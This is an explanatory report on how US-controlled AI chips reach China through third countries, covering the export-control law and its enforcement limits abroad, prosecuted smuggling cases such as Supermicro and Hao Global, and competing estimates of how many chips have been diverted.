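# AI chip diversion through countries without laws to stop it

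## What export controls on AI chips forbid, and where their legal force stops

AI chips are high-performance processors, such as Nvidia's H100, that data centres use to train and run AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has required exporters to get a licence before sending the most powerful of these chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issues the rules as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern American trade in most goods with both civilian and military uses.

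Some chips reach China despite US export controls, through companies in other countries. Officials use the term "diversion" for moving controlled goods to a user or place that the rules forbid. Many of the countries these chips pass through never adopted the American rules, so their police may find that a shipment broke US law but no local law.

Governments single out chips because the other ingredients of AI are so hard to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why computing power is a good target. Outsiders can detect the training of a large model because it takes thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of electricity. Chips are physical objects that sellers can withhold, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy. Regulators can measure computing power, and a handful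 of companies dominate the key steps in making the chips. Using computing power to steer AI development is called compute governance.

Most of that leverage applies at the first sale. After that, control depends on knowing where the chip went. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the American controls rely on someone being able to check who uses a chip after the sale and to detect diversion through third countries, but do not provide the means to do either.

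### The controls of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) added two entries to the US control list, one for chips above a performance threshold and one for computers that contain them. The rule required a licence to export these items to China, re-export them there from another country, or transfer them between parties inside China. BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial. It justified the controls mainly on military grounds, saying that China was using advanced computing to design and test weapons, including nuclear ones, and to speed up military decisions. It also cited the surveillance of Chinese citizens.

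Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but relies on factories in Taiwan to make them, so a rule limited to American-made goods would have missed much of the trade. BIS therefore used a "foreign direct product rule". Under such a rule, as Voetelink (2023) explains in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*, a product made abroad with no American parts still falls under the EAR if its maker used specified American technology, software or equipment. The 2022 version for advanced computing applied when someone knew that the product, or a computer containing it, was bound for China. Voetelink calls this "the thinnest nexus with the US imaginable".

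BIS rewrote the rule a year later, after Nvidia had sold Chinese customers the A800 and H800, modified chips that fell just outside the 2022 definition. The new definition uses total processing performance and performance density, which relates that performance to chip size, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*.

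The controls also came to cover more countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already extended them to Macau, and its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) gives the potential for diversion from Macau to China as one reason. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023, then added dozens of countries that the US government groups together because of arms embargoes, missile technology or other security concerns, except for certain close partners. Applicants in the countries without an arms embargo could generally expect approval, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country.

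Much of the world stayed outside these groups, and a sale there did not need a licence just because of its destination. The rules have since changed. In January 2026, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security moved chips below certain performance limits to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau, so the presumption of denial no longer covers every controlled chip.

### Forbidding an act abroad and punishing it there

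The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* applies the EAR to American goods "wherever located". The bureau's *Guidance on reexports* adds that an American item stays under the regulations no matter how many times it is resold. A trader who has never dealt with an American company can therefore break US law by selling a second-hand server to a neighbour.

International law lets a state regulate conduct abroad if it has a "genuine connection" to what it regulates, and Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* lists several accepted grounds. One is the protective principle, which covers acts by foreigners against the security of the state, such as counterfeiting and espionage. Voetelink concludes that this principle can, in general, justify even the foreign direct product rules, though the United States should explain its reasons better. Other governments may resent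 the American rules, but they would find it hard to show that the rules are simply unlawful.

International law is much stricter about where a state may enforce its laws than about what conduct abroad those laws may cover. The Permanent Court of International Justice drew this distinction in 1927 in *The Case of the SS “Lotus”*, after a French and a Turkish ship had collided on the high seas and Turkey had prosecuted a French officer. The court ruled that Turkey could try him in Turkey for something that had happened elsewhere. But it also held that, without a rule permitting it, a state may not exercise its power "in any form in the territory of another state".

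American agents investigating chip diversion cannot search a warehouse, seize a server or arrest a freight broker in another country unless its government agrees. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, wrote in 2007 that a criminal investigation abroad needs the host authorities' acquiescence, consent or, preferably, help. Mutual legal assistance treaties set out how such help works with some countries. The Service's 2016 report *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* warns that even willing cooperation brings complications, including constitutional limits on joint searches and on using testimony taken abroad in American trials.

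BIS can still act from the United States. It can impose civil penalties, cut a foreign company off from American exports, and put the company on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that may not receive specified US technology without a licence. These measures hurt a business that wants to keep buying American goods, but they probably matter much less to a shell company registered for a single shipment.

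### Why other governments have no duty to help

Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, member states agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. When the Council bans arms sales to a country, every member has to stop such sales from its own territory, and a government without a suitable law has to make one. Many governments enforce these bans badly, but they still have a legal duty that other states can hold them to.

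The chip controls are not based on such a decision, and none is likely while China, as a permanent member of the Council, can veto it. The controls are unilateral, meaning that one country adopted them and other countries have no duty to enforce them. BIS itself called them unilateral in 2022, and promised to replace them with multilateral controls if a relevant export control regime agreed on such controls.

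The export control regime that matters most for chips is the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that agree on lists of conventional arms and dual-use goods. Its decisions do not bind anyone, as Voetelink explains, but members write the lists into their national laws, and countries outside the group often copy them. A small trading nation can therefore have a long, technical control list without having drafted much of it. The American chip controls did not spread this way because Wassenaar works by consensus, and Russia is a member. An entry that the United States wrote alone is not on the list other countries copy, so another government has to decide to add it, and perhaps to accept lost trade and worse relations with Beijing.

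### Four forms of the legal gap

A legal gap exists when diverting a chip breaks US rules but the country where it happens has no law it can apply. This is mostly a problem for transit countries, which goods pass through on the way to another country, lawfully or not. The gap takes four forms, and each needs a different remedy.

The simplest reason a country may be unable to stop AI chip diversion is that the chips are not on its export control list. Exporters need a permit for listed items and generally do not need one for anything else. If a government has not listed AI chips, an accurately declared shipment to China breaks no local law, and customs officers have no ground for stopping it. Ordinary offences such as fraud or a false customs declaration still apply if somebody lied.

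Adding chips to the list does not help much if the law covers too few acts. Export control law can extend to brokering, transit, re-export and sales within a country, but each legislature chooses how far to go. American law is broad. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)*, a change of end user or end use inside one foreign country counts as a regulated transfer. A law that regulates only exports does not cover the import of chips, their resale to a local company with Chinese owners or, perhaps, the days a container spends in a free port. It also does not cover renting a server outside China to a customer in China who uses it over a network, which officials call remote access, because no chip crosses a border.

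Some laws also cover unlisted goods through a catch-all control, which lets the authorities require a permit when an exporter knows or suspects that the goods are for a forbidden use. This may sometimes make up for an incomplete list, but the forbidden uses are often limited to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that carry them. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every state to control trade that could help non-state groups acquire such weapons, and a government can meet that duty without controlling commercial computing. To use a catch-all limited in this way against a chip smuggler, a prosecutor would have to connect a rack of servers, perhaps bought for a Chinese internet company, to a weapons programme.

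Some of the US Bureau of Industry and Security's older controls applied only when an American knowingly contributed to a forbidden use. In 2022 the Bureau said that China's policy of fusing its civilian and military industries made those uses harder to recognise, and it began requiring a licence for American support to the most advanced Chinese chipmaking even where nobody could determine the final use. Countries whose laws depend on a weapons purpose still have the problem that this change addressed.

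In the remaining kind of gap, the country has a law that covers the offence, but the suspects and evidence are abroad. Its police, like the FBI, cannot raid an office in Shenzhen and depend on slow requests for help. Better drafting would close the other gaps, but this one requires cooperation, including from governments that may want the chips to arrive.

### One server and three countries

Suppose an American manufacturer sells a US-made server full of AI chips to a firm in country A, which has said it will use the server in its own data centre. The firm instead resells it to a local trader, who ships it to a warehouse in country B. A freight company then sends it from there to country C. Sending the chips to C requires a US licence, which nobody has obtained. Sales to A and B need no licence if the server stays there.

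On the American side, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 736* sets out ten general prohibitions. Prohibition One forbids unlicensed exports and re-exports of controlled items to the countries the controls cover. Prohibition Five forbids knowingly supplying items to barred users, such as a company on the Entity List, or for barred uses. Prohibition Ten extends to almost everybody else by forbidding anyone who knows of a past or intended violation from buying, selling, financing, storing, transporting or using the item.

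| Act | Does it break US law? | Does it break local law? |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer ships the server to the firm in A | Yes, if C was the real destination; otherwise no | In A, usually not, unless someone lied to customs |
| The firm resells it to a trader in A | Yes, if the firm knows where it is going | In A, not if the law covers only exports |
| The trader ships it to B | Yes, if the trader knows that C is the destination | In A, only if A lists the chips or has a catch-all that fits |
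| A warehouse in B stores it | Yes, if the warehouse knows of the violation | In B, only if B controls goods in transit |
| The freight company sends it to C | Yes, as an unlicensed re-export | In B, only if B lists the chips or has a catch-all that fits |
| The customer in C uses it | Yes, if the customer knows how it arrived | In C, no |

The leg from A to B is also a re-export, since the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.14 Reexport* defines the term as any shipment of an item under the EAR from one foreign country to another. Whether the shipment needs a licence depends on its final destination. The server would need no licence if it were staying in B, but it needs one because it is going on to C. For transshipment through seventeen countries, among them Vietnam, Cambodia and Kazakhstan, BIS also treats passage through the country much like an export to it, so the shipper needs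 a licence whenever a direct sale there would need one.

The American case is harder to prove than it looks because so much of the middle column depends on knowledge. The trader in A may have known everything, or may have sold to what looked like an ordinary customer in B. The evidence that would settle this is spread across four countries, with the purchase order in the United States, the resale contract in A, the warehouse records in B, and the server, with its serial numbers, in C. Even if A and B made every step taken on their soil an offence, a prosecutor in A would still need B's records to show that the trader knew about C, and could not look inside the data centre where the server ended up.

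## How chips are diverted through third countries

US prosecutors have brought at least five criminal cases against a total of 14 defendants over alleged attempts to move Nvidia equipment into China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Most of the alleged routes run through Southeast Asia. The schemes resemble the earlier example of a single server moving from country A to country C. A company places an order under a false pretext, someone names the wrong end user, the goods pass through a country where they could lawfully have stayed, and a broker delivers them to a customer in China. As in that example, US law covers everyone who knowingly helps, but local law may not cover each step.

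### Placing the order

The largest case concerns the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). In March 2026 the US Department of Justice charged three people with conspiring to divert servers to China: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Prosecutors do not name the servers' manufacturer, but most people take it to be Supermicro, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

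According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian company order servers as though for the company's own use. Prosecutors call it only "Company-1", but Bloomberg has identified it as the Thai firm OBON. The indictment charges three individuals and no company. Company-1's server purchases from the manufacturer totaled about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors give a figure for servers that went to China only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth did.

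When a buyer lies to a supplier about where chips are going and then ships them to China, US law treats the shipment as an unlicensed export. Local law may treat the order as fraud on the supplier, and Singapore has brought fraud charges in a case of its own. The chips' destination matters to a fraud charge only because the buyer lied about it.

Other alleged schemes began with a buyer inside the United States. In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and Jing Chen with exporting chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), Ho and Li bought chips through Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never handled a property deal, and Raymond supplied chips through an electronics business in Alabama. Prosecutors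 say the group sent 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100 chips and one of 50 H200 chips.

A sale from one American company to another is not an export, so it needs no export licence. It breaks the export rules, under Prohibition Ten, only if someone involved knows that the chips will leave the country illegally. This stage is also the easiest to investigate, because the suspects, invoices and bank accounts are in the United States.

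Hao Global, a Houston company, bought its chips this way too. Its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty in October 2025.

The Wire China identified the seller as Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina, and found no indication in the court documents that Lenovo took part. Lenovo said it had made a standard domestic sale to a customer who falsified identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked whether Lenovo should have checked more carefully. Under the EAR, being aware of a high probability that something is true counts as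 knowing it, so a seller who ignores obvious warning signs may be liable.

### Vouching for the end user

Sellers of controlled servers ask buyers to state in writing who will use them and where. Two such statements are central to the case against Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English, whom prosecutors charged in March 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in a Thai company's name in October 2023 and certified that they were not destined for China. Chips in 600 of the servers needed a licence for export to China.

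The seller raised questions during a compliance review, and the chipmaker could not verify the Thai end user. The purchase fell through after English had paid over $20 million. An order for 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company also failed. Gerut (2026) reported in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that English's lawyer declined to comment. Gerut could not get comment from Kelly or Zheng.

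Neither order led to a delivery, so Thai export law would not have applied even if it covered the chips. The American charges are for conspiracy, which does not require the shipment to succeed. Hsu likewise told Lenovo that a $55.6 million order was for an AI company in Thailand, when the buyer was a Hong Kong logistics firm. According to The Wire China, BIS agents intercepted the first instalment in Atlanta in February 2025. Thai police had very little to investigate, because Hsu dealt with Lenovo's American compliance staff and the chips never reached Thailand.

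The seller and the US government can also inspect servers after delivery. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed the manufacturer's auditors thousands of non-working replicas in August 2025, after the real servers had gone to China. They also say Sun helped stage replicas again that December and lied to a US Commerce Department officer. US law can punish a lie to an American official abroad, but the host country may have no law against deceiving a foreign inspector or a private auditor.

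### Crossing the transit country

Prosecutors say that Supermicro's servers often went from the United States to the manufacturer's facilities in Taiwan, and from there to Company-1. A logistics company then repackaged them for shipment to China. Importing the servers into Company-1's country was probably lawful, and repackaging goods is not an offence in itself. Whether sending them on broke that country's law depends, as with the server in country B, on its control list and catch-all, and on whether anyone lied to customs. If Bloomberg is right about OBON, the country is Thailand.

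The case against Greg Lui, who owns a Californian technology company, shows why the first leg of a diverted shipment can look legitimate. US authorities arrested Lui on 1 October 2026. Prosecutors allege that he smuggled more than $300 million worth of servers to China using false paperwork and shipments through third countries, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling of US$300 million* (2026) dates the exports to 2023 and 2024, and Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026) gives the route as Malaysia and Singapore.

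The US did not then require a licence for exports to either country, so the paperwork appeared valid when the servers left, EconoTimes reports. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a licence unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. That should make a shipment like this one harder to pass off as routine, but it does not create an offence in any of the five countries.

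The Hao Global case shows how much easier it is to investigate the same conduct when it happens in the United States. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, the owner of a New York technology company, directed workers in American warehouses to replace Nvidia's labels, and that the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Because the warehouses were in the United States, the alleged false papers fell under American law, and BIS could send an undercover agent into a New Jersey warehouse and detain the goods. In a transit country, BIS would have needed the host government's help. Lennart Heim, an AI policy analyst, told The Wire China that many people had suspected smuggling through Malaysia or Singapore, but that this scheme ran directly through the United States, "where law enforcement is much more active".

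Money-laundering charges can give prosecutors another way to pursue chip diversion. The Florida defendants also face these charges, and prosecutors say they received over $3.89 million from China. Transit countries have money-laundering laws too, but many of those laws require an underlying act that is a crime locally. Without an export offence, prosecutors there may have no such act to cite.

Some of these routes also pass through Taiwan. In August 2026, prosecutors in the port city of Keelung indicted nine people and alleged that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China, according to EconoTimes.

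### Shipments in the trade records

Court cases cover only the schemes that investigators caught and could prosecute. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that studies illicit trade, instead examined Southeast Asian trade data, Chinese government records and company registers. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million in total. It also looked into who ultimately controls Megaspeed, a large importer of Nvidia hardware in Singapore.

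The average shipment was worth about $268,000, not much more than a single server in English's order. Together, the 50 shipments were worth less than 3 per cent as much as what prosecutors say left through Company-1 in a few weeks of 2025. C4ADS counted only chips that the records explicitly mention, and it says the true volume is almost certainly larger.

This method also counts only shipments whose customs records name a restricted Nvidia chip. An exporter who names the chip has probably not lied about the contents, so the shipment may be illegal locally only if the country's export control law covers it. Declaring the same chips as generic computer parts breaks ordinary customs law almost anywhere, but those shipments do not appear in the count. The C4ADS shipments may therefore be a better guide to the legal gap than the much larger court cases.

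Some of the early shipments may have been legal even under American rules, depending on the chip model and the date. The period begins in 2023, and Nvidia's A800 fell outside the controls until late that year.

### Selling the chips in China

The final sale takes place in China, where neither American nor Southeast Asian police can act. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* draws on contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026, in which Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. Regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products often handled the sales. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100 chips. Another entry, for two A800 chips and ten gaming cards at Shanghai Maritime University, was still a tender with no contract.

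China does not enforce the American export controls, so dealing in the chips is not a crime there unless somebody evaded Chinese customs. Reselling them without Nvidia's authorisation may cause trouble with Nvidia, but it is not a matter for the Chinese police. A reseller who knows that the chips arrived illegally violates Prohibition Ten under US law, but American agents would have to wait for that person to travel before making an arrest.

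A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy told Gerut that China has consistently opposed the United States "abusing export control measures", and called this a grave violation of market principles and fair competition. On this view, the foreign buyer has done nothing wrong and Washington has overreached, which leaves little room for cooperation over evidence.

C4ADS says most of the institutions it found have ties to the Chinese government and defence industry, though some of those ties are indirect. The contracts and tender list purposes including medical AI, a container terminal and a classroom. The documents do not show that any of the chips went to military work. Nvidia disputes that the Chinese armed forces depend on its products, and told The Wire China that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military. Heim thought quantities like Hao Global's, about 7,000 chips, would be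 too small to train the most advanced models but could still serve research institutes or military users running simulations on smaller clusters.

Nvidia told The Wire China that building data centres from smuggled products is "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", because the company provides no support or repairs for restricted products. If a court confirms Company-1's alleged shipments, they would suggest that some buyers disagreed. Nvidia also told Gerut that its checks had led to prosecutions. The chipmaker's check on the Thai end user in the English case shows how such checks can stop an order before anything ships.

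### Where the cases stand

By December 2026, the American cases had led to guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence, according to EconoTimes. The table gives the latest reported step for the defendants in each case.

| Case | Latest reported step | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026; the court will sentence him on 8 September 2027. Liaw pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large. | AsiaOne, EconoTimes |
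| Hao Global | Hsu and the company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025. Gong and a second businessman, Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty. | Department of Justice, The Wire China |
| Florida | Prosecutors announced charges against four people in November 2025. | Department of Justice |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | Prosecutors announced charges in March 2026. | Department of Justice |
| Lui | Authorities arrested Lui on 1 October 2026 on a three-count indictment. | Department of Justice |

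Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. The plea agreement, which EconoTimes dates to 12 November, requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. That may help their case against Liaw, but it does not prove that Liaw took part in the scheme. Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Supermicro points out that it is not a defendant. It ended its relationship with Sun and cut ties with the other two earlier in 2026.

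The cases also lag behind the trade. Lui's alleged exports took place two or three years before the arrest, and David Rybicki, a lawyer who specialises in such investigations, told Gerut that most take years to develop. The defendants are mostly people whom American police could arrest in the United States. A trader who never leaves Southeast Asia and keeps no records in the United States is much less likely to be among them, however many chips that trader handles.

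### Purchases that were lawful everywhere

Chinese companies have gained control or use of some chips without anyone breaking a law. Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, has been on the Entity List since March 2023, but its subsidiary Aivres is in the United States. Nvidia can deliver chips to Aivres without exporting them, and Aivres can sell servers abroad as other American companies do, as long as the servers do not go to Inspur or another prohibited user.

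In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Aivres had sold servers containing about 2,300 of Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, for use by INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. At the time, the US did not require a licence for sales to Indonesian companies on the basis of destination. If the chips stayed in Indonesia and INF Tech used them remotely, they were not re-exported to China. Indonesia had no reason to treat a telecoms company's import of computers as a crime.

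Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found other Chinese-owned companies in the United States that had leased or sold Nvidia chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Chinese ownership alone does not make such a deal diversion, but the deal would be illegal if, for example, the buyer secretly planned to send the servers on to China, as prosecutors say Company-1 did.

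Changes in US rules also change which chip exports are lawful. On the same day in December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and the Department of Justice announced the Hao Global case, which involved many H200s. Hsu had shipped without a licence when the rules required one, so the new policy did not undo the offence.

For Indosat, by contrast, the same sale would now need a licence under the policy that the Commerce Department announced in November 2026, because the company does not have its headquarters in the United States. An unlicensed shipment would break American law, though the import could remain legal in Indonesia.

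## Estimating how many chips are diverted

No public record shows how many AI chips have reached China in breach of US rules. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that US officials estimated about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips were there, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. Independent researchers' estimates are many times higher. Some add up the alleged cases and correct the sum, and others multiply the number of sellers in China by how many chips each one sells. Economists who study smuggling also look for trade gaps, where one country's recorded exports do not match what its partner records, installs or re-exports.

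### Adding up the alleged cases

The most detailed public estimate is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the world's computing power. Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts known to have failed. The chips on its list total about 157,000, or 282,000 H100-equivalents (H100e), meaning they have as much computing power as 282,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The second number is higher because many of the chips belong to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and one Blackwell B200 counts as about two and a half H100s. The 400 older A100 chips in the Florida case count as only 126 H100e.

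Two cases make up almost 90% of the list. Epoch AI estimates that the Supermicro servers held the equivalent of about 141,000 H100s, and that chips equivalent to about 111,000 H100s may be missing from Megaspeed, which rents out Nvidia hardware. The Supermicro case has not yet gone to trial, and nobody has proved that any Megaspeed chips went to China.

Epoch AI therefore corrects the list for false or exaggerated allegations. It assumes the reports are about 80 per cent accurate overall and uses separate ranges for the two big cases, with $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of diverted servers for Supermicro and zero to 50,000 diverted chips for Megaspeed.

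It then divides by a detection rate, the share of smuggling that has been discovered. Epoch AI puts this rate between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, though a footnote gives the upper end as 60. Because the rate can't be observed directly, Epoch AI drew on research suggesting that about a quarter of tax evasion and a third of corporate fraud is detected. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because investigators who catch a repeat offender also learn about earlier shipments.

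Epoch AI combined these guesses with a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median result was 530,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent range from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

A calculation by hand comes fairly close. The middle of the range is about 106,000 H100e for Supermicro and 56,000 for Megaspeed, the two big cases, and the smaller cases add 30,000, for a total of 192,000. Taking 80 per cent of that gives about 154,000, and dividing by a detection rate of 25 per cent gives roughly 610,000 H100e. A detection rate of 10 per cent would give 1.5 million, and 80 per cent would give 190,000. Almost the whole width of the range comes from the detection rate, which has the least evidence behind it of all these numbers.

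One case makes up half the listed total, so a detection rate of 25 per cent implies that investigators have missed either several more schemes of that size or a very large number of small ones. A company that buys $2.5 billion worth of servers is probably easier to spot than a trader who buys fifty. If so, investigators have found a larger share of the chips than of the schemes, and the estimate is too high.

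But large cases have continued to surface. Prosecutors in Greg Lui's case allege $300 million in exports, more than all but the two largest entries on Epoch AI's list, although some of the alleged exports date from 2023. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports a further case involving 917 servers, or more than 7,000 chips at the usual eight per server.

### Counting sellers in China

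Selling controlled chips is not illegal in China, so dealers there advertise them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts 132 listings on a Chinese forum and two shopping sites, 57 for servers and 75 for single cards. The stock that some sellers claimed would imply about 100,000 H100s in total. Some listings are probably fake, and the largest deals are unlikely to go through a public website, so Grunewald and Fist took the listings mainly as proof that a market exists.

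Grunewald and Fist estimated the number of diverted chips by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal had found about 70 distributors in 2024 and verified 25 of them. Grunewald and Fist allowed for 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month. Near the geometric middle of those ranges, 75 sellers each selling 130 chips a month would sell 117,000 a year.

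They also gave a one-in-five chance that smugglers were using a second route alongside these dealers. Smugglers would set up real cloud companies in Southeast Asia, buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year through each, and send on 40 to 99 per cent of them. The median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 diverted chips, with a 90 per cent range of about 17,000 to nearly 800,000.

The estimate depends heavily on the number of chips per seller. In the news reports that Grunewald and Fist gathered, sellers averaged about 200 chips a year, which is the bottom of their range. At that rate, seventy sellers would move 14,000 chips a year. The much higher top of the range is based on a few reported orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips. Journalists are more likely to hear about large orders, so the reports may overstate the average. But professional smugglers may avoid journalists, which could make the true average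 higher than reported.

Epoch AI used the same method to check the total from its list of cases. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain somewhere and reach a buyer in China, so the two totals should roughly agree. Epoch AI used the CNAS ranges for 2024 and widened the range for the number of sellers in 2025. It also allowed for much bigger dealers between April and July 2025, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved over $1 billion worth of chips in those months. Epoch AI assumed that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through dealers, and scaled up the total to cover the rest.

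This gave a median of 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI combined the two results into its main estimate, a median of 660,000 H100e smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined median is closer to the higher figure, even though Epoch AI gave more weight to the list of cases, because both distributions have long upper tails and averaging random draws from them raises the median. At the median, smuggled chips would supply about a third of China's computing power, and at the top of the range more than half.

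### Why the estimates differ

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives a third estimate. It uses the CNAS figure for 2024 and a similar simulation for 2025. The table gives medians. Epoch AI converted the CNAS figure into H100e and added up ChinaTalk's chip count.

| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100e | 90 per cent range, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
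| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 378,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 466,000 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The CNAS figure is the lowest mainly because it stops at the end of 2024. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI cover the same, longer period, and they disagree more about which chips were smuggled than about how many. Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk assumes, and each Blackwell has two or three times the computing power of an H100. For 2024, ChinaTalk counted CNAS's 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100 equivalents, while Epoch AI arrived at 103,000 because the CNAS mix includes many older A100s.

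The ranges overlap almost completely, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS result, Epoch AI borrowed the CNAS ranges for sellers and sales, and all three rely on much of the same journalism. If the Wall Street Journal had found 30 distributors instead of 70, all three estimates would probably be lower. A single case can also matter a lot, as when the Supermicro charges raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

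The same case makes the official figure of 25,000 chips look low. Prosecutors say $510 million worth of servers went to China in the spring of 2025. At the prices on Epoch AI's list, those servers alone would hold about 16,000 chips.

### Looking for trade gaps

When goods cross a border, the exporting and importing countries each record them, and the two records should match. Fisman and Wei (2004), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, used differences between the two to measure tax evasion. For 1,663 products, they compared the exports to China that Hong Kong recorded in 1998 with the imports from Hong Kong that China recorded. Their "evasion gap" is the logarithm of the exports minus the logarithm of the imports. It is zero when the records agree and grows as more goods go missing from China's records.

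Trade records disagree for many innocent reasons, so a gap proves little by itself. Fisman and Wei found that the gap was larger where importers had more reason to cheat. Each extra percentage point of Chinese tax was associated with a 3 per cent increase in evasion. The gap was smaller when similar products carried higher taxes, which suggests that importers were declaring highly taxed goods as similar goods with lower taxes. In 1996, when Chinese tax rates varied a lot within narrow classes of furniture, the average gap was 64 per cent higher for the most heavily taxed items than for the least taxed. After China introduced uniform rates in 1997, the difference fell to about 3 per cent.

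The importers in that study were hiding goods from Chinese tax officials, whereas chip smugglers mainly need to deceive the supplier, the American authorities and perhaps customs in the transit country. The Chinese import record may be accurate while the export record is false, so a comparison of chip trade records also has to cover what happened inside the transit country.

Suppose a transit country imports $480 million worth of servers in a year. Its data centres install $200 million worth, and its customs service records $100 million in re-exports. That leaves $180 million unexplained:

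480 − 200 − 100 = 180

Some of this gap may be diversion, but ordinary features of trade statistics can also produce one. A distributor may have taken apart $50 million worth of servers and correctly re-exported them under the customs code for computer parts. Another $40 million worth may have been transit cargo that the port counted on arrival but not on departure. A further $30 million worth may have arrived in December and still been in a warehouse at the end of the year. Together, these explanations would reduce the unexplained amount from $180 million to $60 million.

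Errors can also hide diversion. If warehouse staff list $40 million worth of dummy servers as installed, the gap shrinks by that amount even though the real servers are gone. A shipment also counts as explained if a trader declares it as bound for Japan and then sends it to China.

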